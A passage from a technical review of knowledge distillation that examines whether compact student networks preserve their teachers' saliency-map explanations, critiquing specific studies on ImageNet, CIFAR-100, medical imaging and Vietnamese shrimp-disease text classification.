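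The distillation loss suggests why the first step matters more. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, derive the gradient of the teacher term. With the usual factor of T² and the weight alpha, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{s,i}}\big(\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big)=\alpha T\,\big[\sigma_i(z_s/T)-\sigma_i(z_t/T)\big]$$

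Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 4, 0 and 2, so the student has confused the two less likely classes. The gradient for the second class, leaving out alpha, has a size of 0.10 at T = 1, 0.48 at T = 4 and 0.60 at T = 10. Raising T from 1 to 4 makes the gradient almost five times as large, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds less than a quarter, because the T² factor keeps the teacher's influence roughly constant only when T is already high.

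Raising alpha also puts more weight on the teacher's signal and less on the labels. Multiplying the three gradients by alpha/(1 − alpha) gives the strength of the teacher's signal relative to the weight on the labels. For the five distilled students, in the order of the table, this is 0.05, 0.10, 0.48, 0.60 and 4.4. The first two students have similar scores, the next two have similar and mostly lower scores, and the last does worst. Alpha and temperature may therefore both affect localisation by changing the strength of the teacher's signal. This explanation fits the results better than the claim that temperature hardly matters, but five students and an invented set of logits can't prove it.

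The same temperature can also soften different teachers' probabilities by different amounts. A teacher whose logits are twice as large needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities. Luong and colleagues found that the softening varied widely even between images for a single teacher. On CIFAR-100, the entropy of the softened probabilities ranged from about 2 or less, which gave the student little information about similar classes, to 4.5, which is close to the 4.6 of a uniform distribution. When the team used only the true labels for the 5% of images with the lowest entropy, a VGG8 student's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 73.8%.

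The teacher's training might matter too. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its students worse. Czufarow and Babin do not describe how their teacher was trained, but if it was trained with label smoothing, that could help explain why a high alpha reduced the student's accuracy.

### Missing controls

Czufarow and Babin report no repeated runs, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. *Knowledge Distillation Across Teacher Architectures for Compact Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Manisa, Priya and Hossain, 2026) shows how a single run can mislead. The team tried 24 combinations of teacher, temperature and loss weight with one random seed. With a ResNet-50 teacher, T = 4 did worse than the neighbouring temperatures and worse than no distillation, and they suspected the seed was the cause. After retraining six configurations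 with two more seeds, they concluded that small differences were sensitive to the seed. Their best single run scored 0.909 for agreement with clinicians' grades, but that configuration averaged 0.902 over three seeds, compared with 0.880 without distillation. They measured only predictions, so how much localisation scores vary between seeds remains unknown.

Czufarow and Babin started the students from weights already trained on ImageNet and distilled them for 15 more epochs. The undistilled ResNet-34 is probably the starting network without this extra training, because its accuracy is the same in both of their experiments. If so, comparing it with the students combines the effect of the teacher with that of the extra training.

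The paper's most consistent result is that pixel mass fell below the undistilled student's in every setting, and the extra training may have caused most of this drop. Pixel mass fell by 1.6 points at alpha = 0.1, where the teacher had little influence, and by a similar 1.7 to 2.2 points at alpha = 0.5. The teacher may have added a clear further drop only at alpha = 0.9. Training a student for the same 15 passes at alpha = 0 would test this explanation.

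Czufarow and Babin do not explain how they matched the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the networks predict to the 20 VOC classes that the masks outline. VOC has a class for people, for example, but ImageNet has no general equivalent. If a network predicts "bicycle" and the mask outlines the rider, an accurate map will score poorly. Such mismatches might partly explain why the coarse scores were only about 10%. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that the brightest pixel of their VOC-trained teacher's map usually fell on the object.

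### Coarse and pixel-level maps

Czufarow and Babin conclude that logit distillation transfers the location of a teacher's attention more readily than its pixel-level structure. They didn't test this directly, because they compared the students' maps with human masks, not with the teacher's maps.

At the two settings where the teacher's influence was weakest, pixel mass accuracy fell but pixel rank accuracy rose by about one point. This can happen because rank accuracy depends only on where the highest-scoring pixels are, while mass accuracy depends on the whole map. Suppose an object covers the first two pixels of a four-pixel image. The map (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0) has a mass accuracy of 0.83 and a rank accuracy of 0.5, because one of its two highest scores is in the background. The map (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) has a lower mass accuracy, 0.67, but a rank accuracy of 1. The distilled students' strongest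 pixels may have been better placed even though more of the total score fell on the background.

Guided Grad-CAM also tends to trace edges, so a fall in pixel mass might mean that the student relies on different details, or only that its maps include more background edges. Czufarow and Babin recommend adding SHAP and LRP, which would help separate these possibilities.

Still, the contrast is a good reason to report both kinds of map. With alpha at 0.5 and T at 1, coarse mass was 5.9% higher and pixel mass 8.6% lower than the undistilled student's, so someone who looked only at Grad-CAM would have concluded that distillation improved the explanations.

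### Twelve pairs of architectures

A second experiment by Czufarow and Babin paired three teachers with four students. The table gives mass accuracy in percent.

| Network | Coarse: undistilled | From ResNet-152 | From EfficientNet-B7 | From ViT-L | Pixel: undistilled | From ResNet-152 | From EfficientNet-B7 | From ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 22.8 | 18.5 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
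| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| MobileNetV4 small | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| ViT-S | 5.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| The teacher itself | – | 8.9 | 7.5 | 10.0 | – | 33.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The small vision transformer, ViT-S, gained the most. With ResNet-152 as its teacher, its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 80.8% and all four localisation scores improved. Most of the convolutional students lost accuracy, and the rest gained almost none. Czufarow and Babin attribute the difference to the transformer's flexibility and to a "student bottleneck" in convolutional networks, whose built-in structure limits what they can learn from a teacher.

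The results only partly fit this account. EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional student, gained pixel-level localisation with every teacher and lost coarse mass, although the paper's discussion describes convolutional students as consistently losing pixel-level localisation. ViT-S improved on all four scores only with ResNet-152 as its teacher. Its pixel rank fell slightly with EfficientNet-B7, and it lost more than half of its pixel mass with ViT-L, a larger transformer.

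ViT-S also ended up 2.5 points more accurate than its ResNet-152 teacher, which is listed at 78.3%. The student's starting weights may have left a lot of room for improvement, in which case further training on labels alone might have produced some of the gains.

For ResNet-34, the measured effect of distillation on coarse mass depends heavily on the undistilled student's score. The undistilled network has the same accuracy in both experiments, but its coarse mass is 9.15% in the first and 6.3% in the second. The students distilled from ResNet-152 have nearly the same coarse mass, 8.2% (with alpha = 0.5 and T = 4) and 8.3%, so distillation appears to reduce it by 10.2% in the first experiment and raise it by 31.7% in the second. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its results can't establish whether distillation improved this student's coarse localisation. Pixel mass fell in both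 experiments, by 10.8% and 19.0%.

Two of the entries for ViT-L also need caution. The text describes the EfficientNet-B0 student's pixel mass as "anticipated", at 5.8% to 6.0%, so the 6.0% in the table may be a forecast. The ViT-S student has almost exactly the same four localisation scores as ViT-L. The student may have matched its teacher's localisation unusually closely, including its weak pixel-level scores, or the table may contain an error. The paper doesn't discuss the match.

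The choice of teacher made little difference to the convolutional students. The three teachers' pixel mass ranges from 3.2% to 33.9%, but that of their ResNet-34 students ranges only from 18.3% to 18.7%. This supports the idea that the student's own architecture largely determines its localisation. It also fits the suspicion about extra training, since students with very different teachers all fell from 22.8% to nearly the same value. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues likewise found that logit distillation removed most of the difference between two teachers with different explanations.

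Comparing pixel scores between architectures is riskier than comparing students of the same kind. Guided backpropagation was designed for networks with ReLU units, which ResNets use. EfficientNets and vision transformers use smoother activation functions, so the method may work differently on them. Their pixel scores are much lower than the ResNets' even before distillation.

### The amount of data

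How much a student gains from its teacher also depends on how many training images it has. In October 2025, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's training set, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, with gains in percentage points over training on labels.

| Share of the training set | Accuracy with labels (%) | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
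|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Distillation helped most when the student had a small share of the data, usually between 5% and 30%. Label smoothing helped by about half a point regardless of the share. The team therefore rejects the view that distillation is merely a form of label smoothing. An experiment on only the full dataset would have found a difference of less than two points between the two methods.

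Distillation's advantage over training on labels can also reverse. A further test used teachers pretrained on a much larger collection of images, with only their final layer retrained for each new task. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, distillation gave 41.4% accuracy and training on labels gave 35.8%. On 75,750 photographs of food, training on labels did better, with 81.8% against 75.1%.

Prediction agreement follows the same pattern in the ImageNet results from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. With 50 images per class, logit distillation raised a ResNet-18's agreement with its ResNet-34 teacher from 24.8% to 55.5%. With 200 images per class, it rose from 50.2% to 71.9%, but with the full dataset it rose by only 4.4 points.

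If saliency maps behave like predictions, distillation should increase their similarity to the teacher's maps most when training images are scarce. Neither experiment tests this, because both measure predictions or internal features, which can match even when attributions differ. Computing saliency maps for the same pairs of distilled and undistilled students would show whether explanation agreement also depends on the amount of data.

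Czufarow and Babin recommend keeping the temperature low to preserve localisation, but Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased the gain in accuracy, particularly with little data. Someone with few training images might therefore have to choose between a more accurate student and a heatmap with better localisation, although no study has measured both at different dataset sizes.

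### Comparing the studies' settings

The table lists the main settings of five studies that compared the explanations of teachers or students. Alpha is the teacher's share of the total loss weight, whatever notation each paper uses.

| Study | Teacher → student | Student's share of teacher's parameters | Alpha | T | Student's starting weights | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | VGG16 → narrower VGG16 | 2% for the smallest | Not reported | Not reported | Random | Grad-CAM, excitation backprop, LRP, RAP |
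| Ojha and colleagues | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | About half | 0.5 | 4 | Random | Grad-CAM |
| Same | VGG-19 → VGG-11 | Over 90% | 0.17 | 4 | Random | Grad-CAM |
| Wilfling and colleagues | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV3-small | About 10% | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 | 50 | Not stated | Grad-CAM and three variants |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | About half | 1 | Tuned | Random | Grad-CAM |
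| Czufarow and Babin | ResNet-152 → ResNet-34 | About a third | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1, 4, 10 | Pretrained on ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM |

These differences largely remove the conflict between two findings. Ojha and colleagues found that distilled students had heatmaps closer to the teacher's than undistilled students did, while Park and colleagues found that their students' heatmaps were far from the teacher's. Park's students were much smaller relative to their teacher and lacked its pretraining, so their heatmaps could differ greatly from the teacher's even if distillation had brought them closer. Day's student project weakly supports this reading.

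Differences in the teacher's influence may also explain why some of the localisation results disagree. Wilfling and colleagues found that distillation worsened localisation at every alpha they tried, down to 0.25. Czufarow and Babin's main experiment showed small gains in coarse localisation only where the teacher's influence was weakest. When it was stronger, their student also did worse than the undistilled one. This explanation assumes that Wilfling's team used the T² factor, which is missing from their printed loss.

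The two studies still disagree about students that learn mostly or entirely from the teacher. In Wilfling's experiment, students trained at alpha = 1 were the most accurate and localised better than those trained on mixtures. In Czufarow and Babin's, the student trained at alpha = 0.9 was the least accurate and localised worst. The remaining 10% weight on labels seems too small to explain the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in temperature, architecture, number of classes and length of training. Training Czufarow and Babin's ResNet-34 at alpha = 1, and for much longer than 15 passes, would test two of the possible causes.

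## Evidence from medical imaging

The experiments on photographs did not measure everything clinicians need from a student's heatmap. When a small network on a portable X-ray machine reports pneumonia and highlights the lower left lung, the highlight helps a radiologist only if the network based its answer on that area. The highlight should also be fine enough to separate diseased tissue from the healthy tissue beside it, and give some warning when the diagnosis is wrong. Agreement with the teacher matters when a hospital has audited only the teacher.

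Heatmaps are harder to judge for scans of healthy patients than for photographs of huskies. A heatmap can highlight a tumour, but the evidence for "no tumour" may come from the whole scan, so it isn't clear what a good heatmap of a healthy scan would highlight.

Medical studies of distillation differ in how much their heatmaps can prove. Showing the student's heatmap alone establishes only that it looks plausible, while showing the teacher's beside it reveals whether the two match in the chosen example. A similarity score over many images is stronger evidence of agreement, and scoring the heatmaps against marked lesions measures how well they locate the lesions. Altering the image tests whether the student depends on the highlighted area. As with photographs, isolating the effect of distillation also requires heatmaps from an undistilled student.

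### Heatmaps side by side

Chest X-rays are a common test case because clinics want classifiers that run on cheap hardware. In *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for On-device Chest X-Ray Classification*, Termritthikun, Umer and colleagues (2023) proposed using distillation to shrink a classifier that can detect several findings at once to fit on such devices.

Mir and Rizvi (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification*, compared the heatmaps of teachers and students by eye. They used 33,920 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other lung infections or healthy lungs, and 25,000 microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The student was OFA-595, a compact network designed for small devices, and the teachers included VGG19 and two transformer-based networks. They made the heatmaps with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the class score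 rises when only the region highlighted by that map remains visible.

On the tissue images, the teacher and student both highlighted dense cells and abnormal tissue. On the X-rays, the teacher highlighted broad areas of the lungs and the student a smaller area, especially in a patient with an infection other than COVID-19. Mir and Rizvi describe the student's narrower map as more refined and conclude that the student's maps consistently align with the teacher's. Without an outline of the infected area for comparison, the narrower map could equally mean that the student missed part of the disease. Mir and Rizvi give no numerical score for how closely the maps agree or how accurately they locate disease.

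In their baseline results, OFA-595, presumably trained without a teacher, reached 96.1% accuracy on the tissue images. The student reached 97.2% with Visformer-S, one of the transformer-based teachers, but only 92.4% with VGG19. Distillation evidently helped or hurt the student depending on the teacher, so it would have been useful to see how an undistilled student's heatmaps differed.

In *Knowledge Distillation from Medical Vision Foundation Models to Lightweight Networks*, Liu (2026) trained nearly all the models needed for a proper comparison. One teacher was RETFound, a transformer with 307 million parameters pretrained on about 900,000 retinal images. The other was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters pretrained on ordinary photographs. Liu distilled each teacher into two small networks, trained the same small networks without a teacher, and repeated everything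 with three random seeds.

The two teachers' Grad-CAM maps differed on photographs of skin lesions: ConvNeXt's followed the edges and texture of the lesion, while RETFound's were diffuse. Liu warns that some of the diffuseness may come from applying Grad-CAM to a transformer. The study includes four maps from each teacher but none from a student, so it doesn't show whether ConvNeXt's students inherited its sharper focus. Computing maps for the existing students would test this without training new models.

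In the same study, distilling from a large medical model did not guarantee a better student. On the skin images, the smaller student's balanced accuracy, which gives every disease equal weight, was 0.778 without a teacher, 0.826 with ConvNeXt and 0.763 with RETFound, the medical model. The drop with RETFound is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it may be due to chance.

### Numerical agreement with two teachers

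*Efficient and explainable histopathology for cancer detection using dual-teacher distillation* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026) measured explanation agreement most directly of these studies. The models classified small patches of stomach tissue as normal or cancerous. The teachers were a DenseNet-121 with a second input for the tissue stain (14.6 million parameters) and a ResNet-50 (24.1 million), and the student was a MobileNet-V2 (0.74 million). The team averaged the two teachers' distillation losses and trained the student with alpha = 0.5 and temperature T = 5.

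The study computed integrated gradients maps for all three networks and compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1.

| Patch size (pixels) | Student and DenseNet-121 | Student and ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

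The team concludes that the student learned from its teachers to attend to fine-grained diagnostic features and did not rely on false correlations in the background. The scores don't support the second claim, because a student that copied a teacher's reliance on the background would also score highly. The dataset has no outlines of cancerous areas within patches, so the team could not measure localisation.

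The first claim depends on what SSIM would be for unrelated networks, and it could be high for two reasons. First, SSIM is close to 1 where both maps are almost blank. If the same 80% of both maps were blank and the remaining 20% had a similarity of only 0.25, the average would still be 0.85. Second, integrated gradients scale with each pixel's difference from the baseline. That difference is the same for all three networks, so the tissue pattern can appear in all three maps even if the gradients differ.

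The SSIM between the two teachers' maps would have shown how much similarity arises without distillation, because neither teacher learned from the other. The student's maps are almost equally close to both teachers' maps, which suggests that the teachers' maps also resemble each other.

Ahmad and colleagues compared the student's internal features with those of its two teachers, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. The student scored 0.68 to 0.78 with DenseNet-121 and 0.64 to 0.75 with ResNet-50, while the teachers scored 0.55 to 0.67 with each other. This is some evidence that the student took on features from both. But all three networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the comparison included no undistilled student to show how similar the features would have been without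 distillation.

The error analysis is the most useful part for a clinician. Ahmad and colleagues show three patches, one of each size, that a teacher classified correctly but the student did not. In the missed cancers, the student's map highlighted harmless connective tissue instead of subtle changes in the cell nuclei and glands. In the false alarms, it highlighted crowded cells that only looked malignant. They call this "attention drift" and attribute it to the student's limited capacity.

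An average over all test patches can hide this kind of failure. At the largest patch size, the student was wrong on only 1.67% of patches. If the SSIM were 0.89 on the patches it got right and 0.30 on those it got wrong, the average would still be 0.88. The team doesn't report SSIM separately for the two groups.

Some of the paper's numbers also need confirmation. At all three patch sizes, lowering the temperature from 5 to 2 reduced accuracy by exactly 0.40 points, and raising it to 10 reduced accuracy by exactly 0.20 points. Changing the loss weight produced the same pattern, with drops of exactly 0.30 and 0.15 points. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to produce such identical differences, since the paper's accuracy figures vary by about 0.12 points between seeds.

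In *Feature-based knowledge distillation for explainable detection of pulmonary diseases*, Bacco, Matarrese and colleagues (2025) distilled VGG19 into the smaller MobileNet to distinguish four lung conditions on chest X-rays, matching the networks' features in order to transfer explanations. With limited training data, their method improved both the F1 score and explainability by up to 4% over methods that match explanations directly, which also need more computation. This suggests that matching features can produce similar explanations with less computation. However, 4% is the best case, and it is unclear from the abstract whether "explainability" means agreement with VGG19 or overlap with diseased tissue, one of which could improve while the other worsens.

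### Deletion and insertion on blood cells

Reddy, Lathvik and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid multi-model framework with knowledge distillation*, trained two students to distinguish microscope images of healthy blood from those of blood with sickle-cell disease, which bends red blood cells into a crescent. The students had the same architecture, with 0.65 million parameters each, but one was distilled from DenseNet121 and the other from MobileNetV2. The team tested how the students responded to altered images, in addition to showing visual explanations.

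They computed Grad-CAM maps for both students and scored them with insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better.

| Student's teacher | Class | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Diseased | 0.781 | 0.426 |
| DenseNet121 | Healthy | 0.734 | 0.486 |
| MobileNetV2 | Diseased | 0.785 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | Healthy | 0.742 | 0.475 |

Restoring the highlighted areas first evidently raises the student's confidence early. Reddy and colleagues explain the moderate deletion scores by noting that an image contains several sickle cells, so removing one leaves others for the network to detect. This explanation is plausible, but without a score for removing areas in random order, it's impossible to tell how much the heatmap contributed.

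The healthy images give some reason for doubt. The team describes their heatmaps as weak and diffuse, yet their insertion scores are only about 0.04 lower than those for diseased images, so the location of the highlights may not matter much to the score. With two classes, a deletion score below 0.5 also probably means that the student classified many partly erased healthy images as diseased. Erasing part of an image can't add a sickle cell, so the student may have reacted to the missing area itself.

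The maps are also very coarse. The student's last convolutional layer has only a 3 by 3 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the maps came from that layer, as is usual with Grad-CAM, each grid square covers an area about 75 pixels wide. Such a map can show roughly which part of the sample mattered, but it can't reliably pick out one bent cell among its neighbours.

The heatmaps also don't explain the final diagnosis. The complete system passes 512 features from each of the two students to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares them with stored examples. Grad-CAM needs gradients, so it explains each student's own prediction instead. The DenseNet121 student was 85.9% accurate on its own, and the complete system was 96.6% accurate. The system was therefore right and that student wrong on at least a tenth of the test images. In those cases, a clinician could see a correct diagnosis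 beside a heatmap from a student that had reached the opposite one.

Reddy's team used SHAP to explain the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the resulting values apply to the 1,024 extracted features, not to pixels. They might show that feature 217 from one student counted strongly towards "diseased", but nobody knows what feature 217 means or where in the image it came from. The plots show that the classifier drew on features from both students, which supports combining the students but does not show whether they preserved their teachers' explanations.

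The team published insertion and deletion scores only for the distilled students, although it had also trained both teachers and an undistilled student. Scores for the undistilled student would have been especially informative. Distillation raised accuracy by about 22 points, from 63.9%, and a change that large probably altered what the network relied on.

### A student used to make its teacher transparent

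In *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distil a DenseNet121 into a student network with five convolutional layers, few enough to look at one by one. They treat the student as a way to make the classifier's decisions visible. They tested the method on brain scans for tumours and Alzheimer's disease, and on photographs of the retina.

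Jiang and colleagues average all the feature maps in each layer of the student into one image. Like the maps used in attention transfer, this image shows where the layer is active but not which activity counted towards the diagnosis. On the tumour scans, the fifth layer's image showed activity across most of the area, including the tumour. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the pooling layers, which reduce the resolution.

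In one study, researchers compared the student's explanation images with Grad-CAM and SHAP maps computed on the teacher. Their fidelity score is the network's confidence in the true class on an altered image divided by its confidence on the original. They considered a score near 1 good.

| Average fidelity | Grad-CAM on teacher | SHAP on teacher | Averaged maps on student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
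| Eye disease | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.913 |

In the printed results, the student's pictures score lowest on two of the three datasets. The tumour average appears to be a mistake, because the three values used to calculate it average 0.936, which would put the student's pictures second.

These scores are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they used each explanation to alter the image. If they erased the highlighted area, a high score would be bad, since erasing what a faithful explanation highlights should lower the network's confidence, but if they erased everything else, a high score would be good. The comparison also changes both the explanation method and the network, so a higher score might only mean that one network is less sensitive to altered images.

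Even a perfect score for the student's explanations would be evidence about the teacher, DenseNet121, only if both models relied on the same parts of the image, and similar accuracy doesn't establish that. On the retinal photographs, the teacher was 98.4% accurate and the best student 93.5%, so for at least 4.9% of the images, the student's explanation was for a wrong diagnosis that the teacher didn't make.

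The printed loss raises a more basic question about whether the student learned from the teacher at all. In the notation used earlier, with y as the true label, the soft part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_c \sigma_c(y/T)\,\log\sigma_c(z_t/T)$$

The student's logits don't appear in this term, so it has no influence on training, and the student would learn only from the true labels. Elsewhere the paper describes the student as learning from the teacher's soft labels, so the code may use a different formula. If the code follows the printed one, the students were trained without distillation, and we can learn no more about DenseNet121 from their pictures than from those of any other small network trained on the same scans.

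Jiang and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM and SHAP on the student, which made SHAP about four times faster, at roughly 16 seconds per image instead of 68. They present the student's maps only as pictures. A numerical comparison with the teacher's maps would have directly tested whether the student's maps can substitute for them. The faster SHAP is useful to a hospital that wants to explain the student's own diagnoses, but if it wants to know why the teacher made a diagnosis, running SHAP on the teacher is better, even at 68 seconds per image.

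### How much heatmaps change without distillation

None of the studies by Mir, Liu, Ahmad, Reddy and Jiang reports heatmap results for a student described as trained without distillation. This omission matters because research on ordinary medical classifiers shows that heatmaps can change a great deal when researchers retrain the same network.

Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested whether eight kinds of saliency map found abnormalities, changed when the network's weights were randomised, and stayed similar across retrained networks and across architectures. Every method failed at least one test. Five methods failed the random-weights test on one dataset, and two failed it on the other. Most of the eight methods were also less repeatable than localisation networks, which learn to mark the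 abnormality directly.

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied similar tests to pneumonia classifiers, using boxes drawn around the affected areas of the lungs.

A later glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, measured how much saliency maps varied between networks of the same architecture trained on five overlapping portions of a set of retinal photographs. With VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between two networks' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25, and the highest values were around 0.5. ResNet50 and Xception had higher medians. Part of the variation may come from differences in the training images.

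*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained chest X-ray classifiers five times, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the brightest parts of their saliency maps with areas that experts had marked. The overlap varied substantially from run to run. A single distilled student could therefore look better or worse than an undistilled one by chance.

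With variation this large, little of a student's disagreement with its teacher may be due to distillation. Suppose two separately trained teachers agree at 0.20, which is within the range for glaucoma, and the student agrees with its teacher at 0.15. The student's disagreement is 0.85, but retraining the teacher would alone produce a disagreement of 0.80. The student's smaller size might account for the remaining 0.05.

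A student might also resemble its teacher more than a second teacher would, because it learns from that particular teacher's outputs. In the same example, a student agreement of 0.40 would be good evidence that distillation transferred something specific to that teacher, even though 0.40 sounds low. Ahmad's SSIM of 0.88 can't be compared with the correlations for glaucoma, because the two measures respond differently to blank areas and the images are different. Interpreting it requires measuring SSIM between retrained teachers on the same patches.

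Some medical explanations seem to repeat well. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* trained networks 20 times to predict age group and sex from brain scans, each time with a different random selection of training and test data. It reports robust estimates of how much each brain region contributed to the predictions. Training on 10,000 scans and comparing whole regions instead of single pixels should both reduce noise. An audit might therefore carry over more reliably if it measures how much a network relies on tissue outside the lungs across a thousand patients than if it examines one patient's exact heatmap.

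### Whether a heatmap should repeat

Researchers disagree about what low repeatability means. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* argues that a saliency map should depend only on the input image, and treats differences between architectures as a fault. This makes sense for finding a lesion, because retraining the network doesn't change the lesion's location.

A saliency map that depended only on the image couldn't explain a particular network. If one classifier detects pneumonia from the lungs and another from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, their maps should differ. An image-only map would be the same for both, so an auditor couldn't use it to discover that the second classifier relies on the label. It would also fail the random-weights test that Arun's team used.

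If an explanation changes after distillation, the right response therefore depends on whether the student uses the image differently from the teacher. A hospital could check this by covering the label on the image and comparing how far each network's pneumonia score falls. None of the medical distillation studies made this comparison.

### Lesion outlines and expert judgement

Outlines drawn by experts allow a direct check of localisation, but the score depends heavily on the network and on who drew the outlines. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared saliency maps with areas that four people marked on CT scans of bodies in suspected drowning cases. The overlap score is the shared area divided by the combined area, as in network dissection.

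AlexNet, an early and simple convolutional network, had a median overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. The InResV2 maps covered all of the marked area but also so much else that they were of little use for finding it. None of these networks learned from a teacher, so a change of architecture alone can produce a large difference in localisation. Distillation in medicine usually changes the architecture too. Ahmad's team, for example, went from ResNet-50 to MobileNet-V2.

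AlexNet's median overlap also depended on the annotator. It was 0.42 with one person's markings and 0.52 with another's. If distillation changed a localisation score by 0.05, it would be worth checking whether the change had the same direction for every annotator before calling the student's explanations better or worse.

Experts can also contribute before distillation. *Effective Knowledge Capturing from Multiple Teachers to Enrich Medical Image Classification* extracts individual filters from several teachers and compares them with radiomics features, which are measurable properties of medical images. Doctors choose which filters to keep, and a compact student learns to reproduce them. The student had at least 56.3% fewer trainable parameters and a reported fidelity of 99.3%. A domain expert who inspected the results found the approach promising for building trust.

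Letting a doctor reject filters that respond to the wrong thing is a sensible way to keep a known fault from reaching the student. But the method controls only which filters the student copies, and the student can still give one good filter too much weight when combining them. Checking for that would require an explanation of the student's complete prediction.

### New hospitals and networks that mark the disease

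A heatmap that works at one hospital may fail at another with different scanners or patients. Mir and Rizvi acknowledge that their networks may have fitted the patients and imaging methods in their two datasets, and that a student may inherit its teacher's biases. Ahmad and colleagues tested their student on colon tissue from another dataset. Its accuracy was only 60% to 61% before further training and up to 94.1% afterwards. They stress that this did not test stomach cancer detection across several hospitals, and they give no heatmap comparison for the colon tissue, so it's unknown whether the student and teachers still agreed when accuracy fell.

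Even Ahmad's main test may have been easier than a test on slides from a new hospital. The researchers cut 600 slides into patches and balanced the normal and cancerous patches across the training and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept all the patches from each slide in the same set. If patches from one slide appeared in both sets, a network could do better on the test by recognising that slide's staining. The teacher and student might then agree because both had learned the same accidental cue.

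Arun and colleagues recommend that doctors who mainly want to locate disease use a network that detects or outlines it, rather than a classifier's saliency map. Such networks can also be distilled. Dang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring lightweight knowledge distillation with adversarial attack*, distil a network that outlines the coronary arteries on X-ray images. The student learns from similarities in the networks' internal features and pixel-level predictions, and from hand-drawn outlines.

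With this design, the network outputs the location, so training can correct it directly and researchers can score it against the drawn outlines. A classifier trained only on the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" gets no such correction for location. Even when the outline is accurate, the diagnosis needs its own test, because a student network could trace a tumour perfectly and still classify it as malignant based on which scanner took the image.

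## Evidence from text, tabular data and other applications

In text and tables, the features are words and columns, and Shapley values are the usual explanation. An attribution to the word "pale" or the column "income" is easier to check than a coarse heatmap. For a table with ten columns, Shapley values also take less computation to estimate, and the earlier bound on their differences is more useful. But direct comparisons of a teacher's attributions with its student's are hard to find outside image classification, and the existing results can't establish whether the pattern seen with images holds elsewhere.

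### Descriptions of shrimp diseases

Nguyen, Nguyen and Quach (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Loss Distillation Framework for Efficient and Interpretable Shrimp Disease Text Classification*, trained networks to recognise ten shrimp diseases from short Vietnamese descriptions of symptoms. The dataset has 979 descriptions, 196 of them for testing. The teacher is PhoBERT-base, a Vietnamese language model with 135 million parameters. The student has 80 million parameters and uses only PhoBERT's first four layers, with a small added module.

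The team compared seven losses at alpha = 0.8 and T = 3. Four of them compare the student's outputs with the teacher's: KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL), and the mean squared error and cosine similarity between the logits. The supervised contrastive, center and triplet losses group the student's internal features by disease. As the paper describes them, they use the true labels, not the teacher's outputs.

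To compare explanations, the team ran LIME on both networks, removing random words instead of hiding patches of an image. The team kept the five most influential words for each network and compared the weights a of the words W that appeared on both lists:

$$g=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\big|a_t(w)-a_s(w)\big|$$

A description counted as a mismatch if g exceeded 0.15. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds.

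| Loss | Accuracy (%) | LIME mismatches out of 196 | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 88.67 | 3 | 0.0179 |
| Mean squared error | 88.16 | 3 | 0.0186 |
| Cosine | 89.18 | 1 | 0.0097 |
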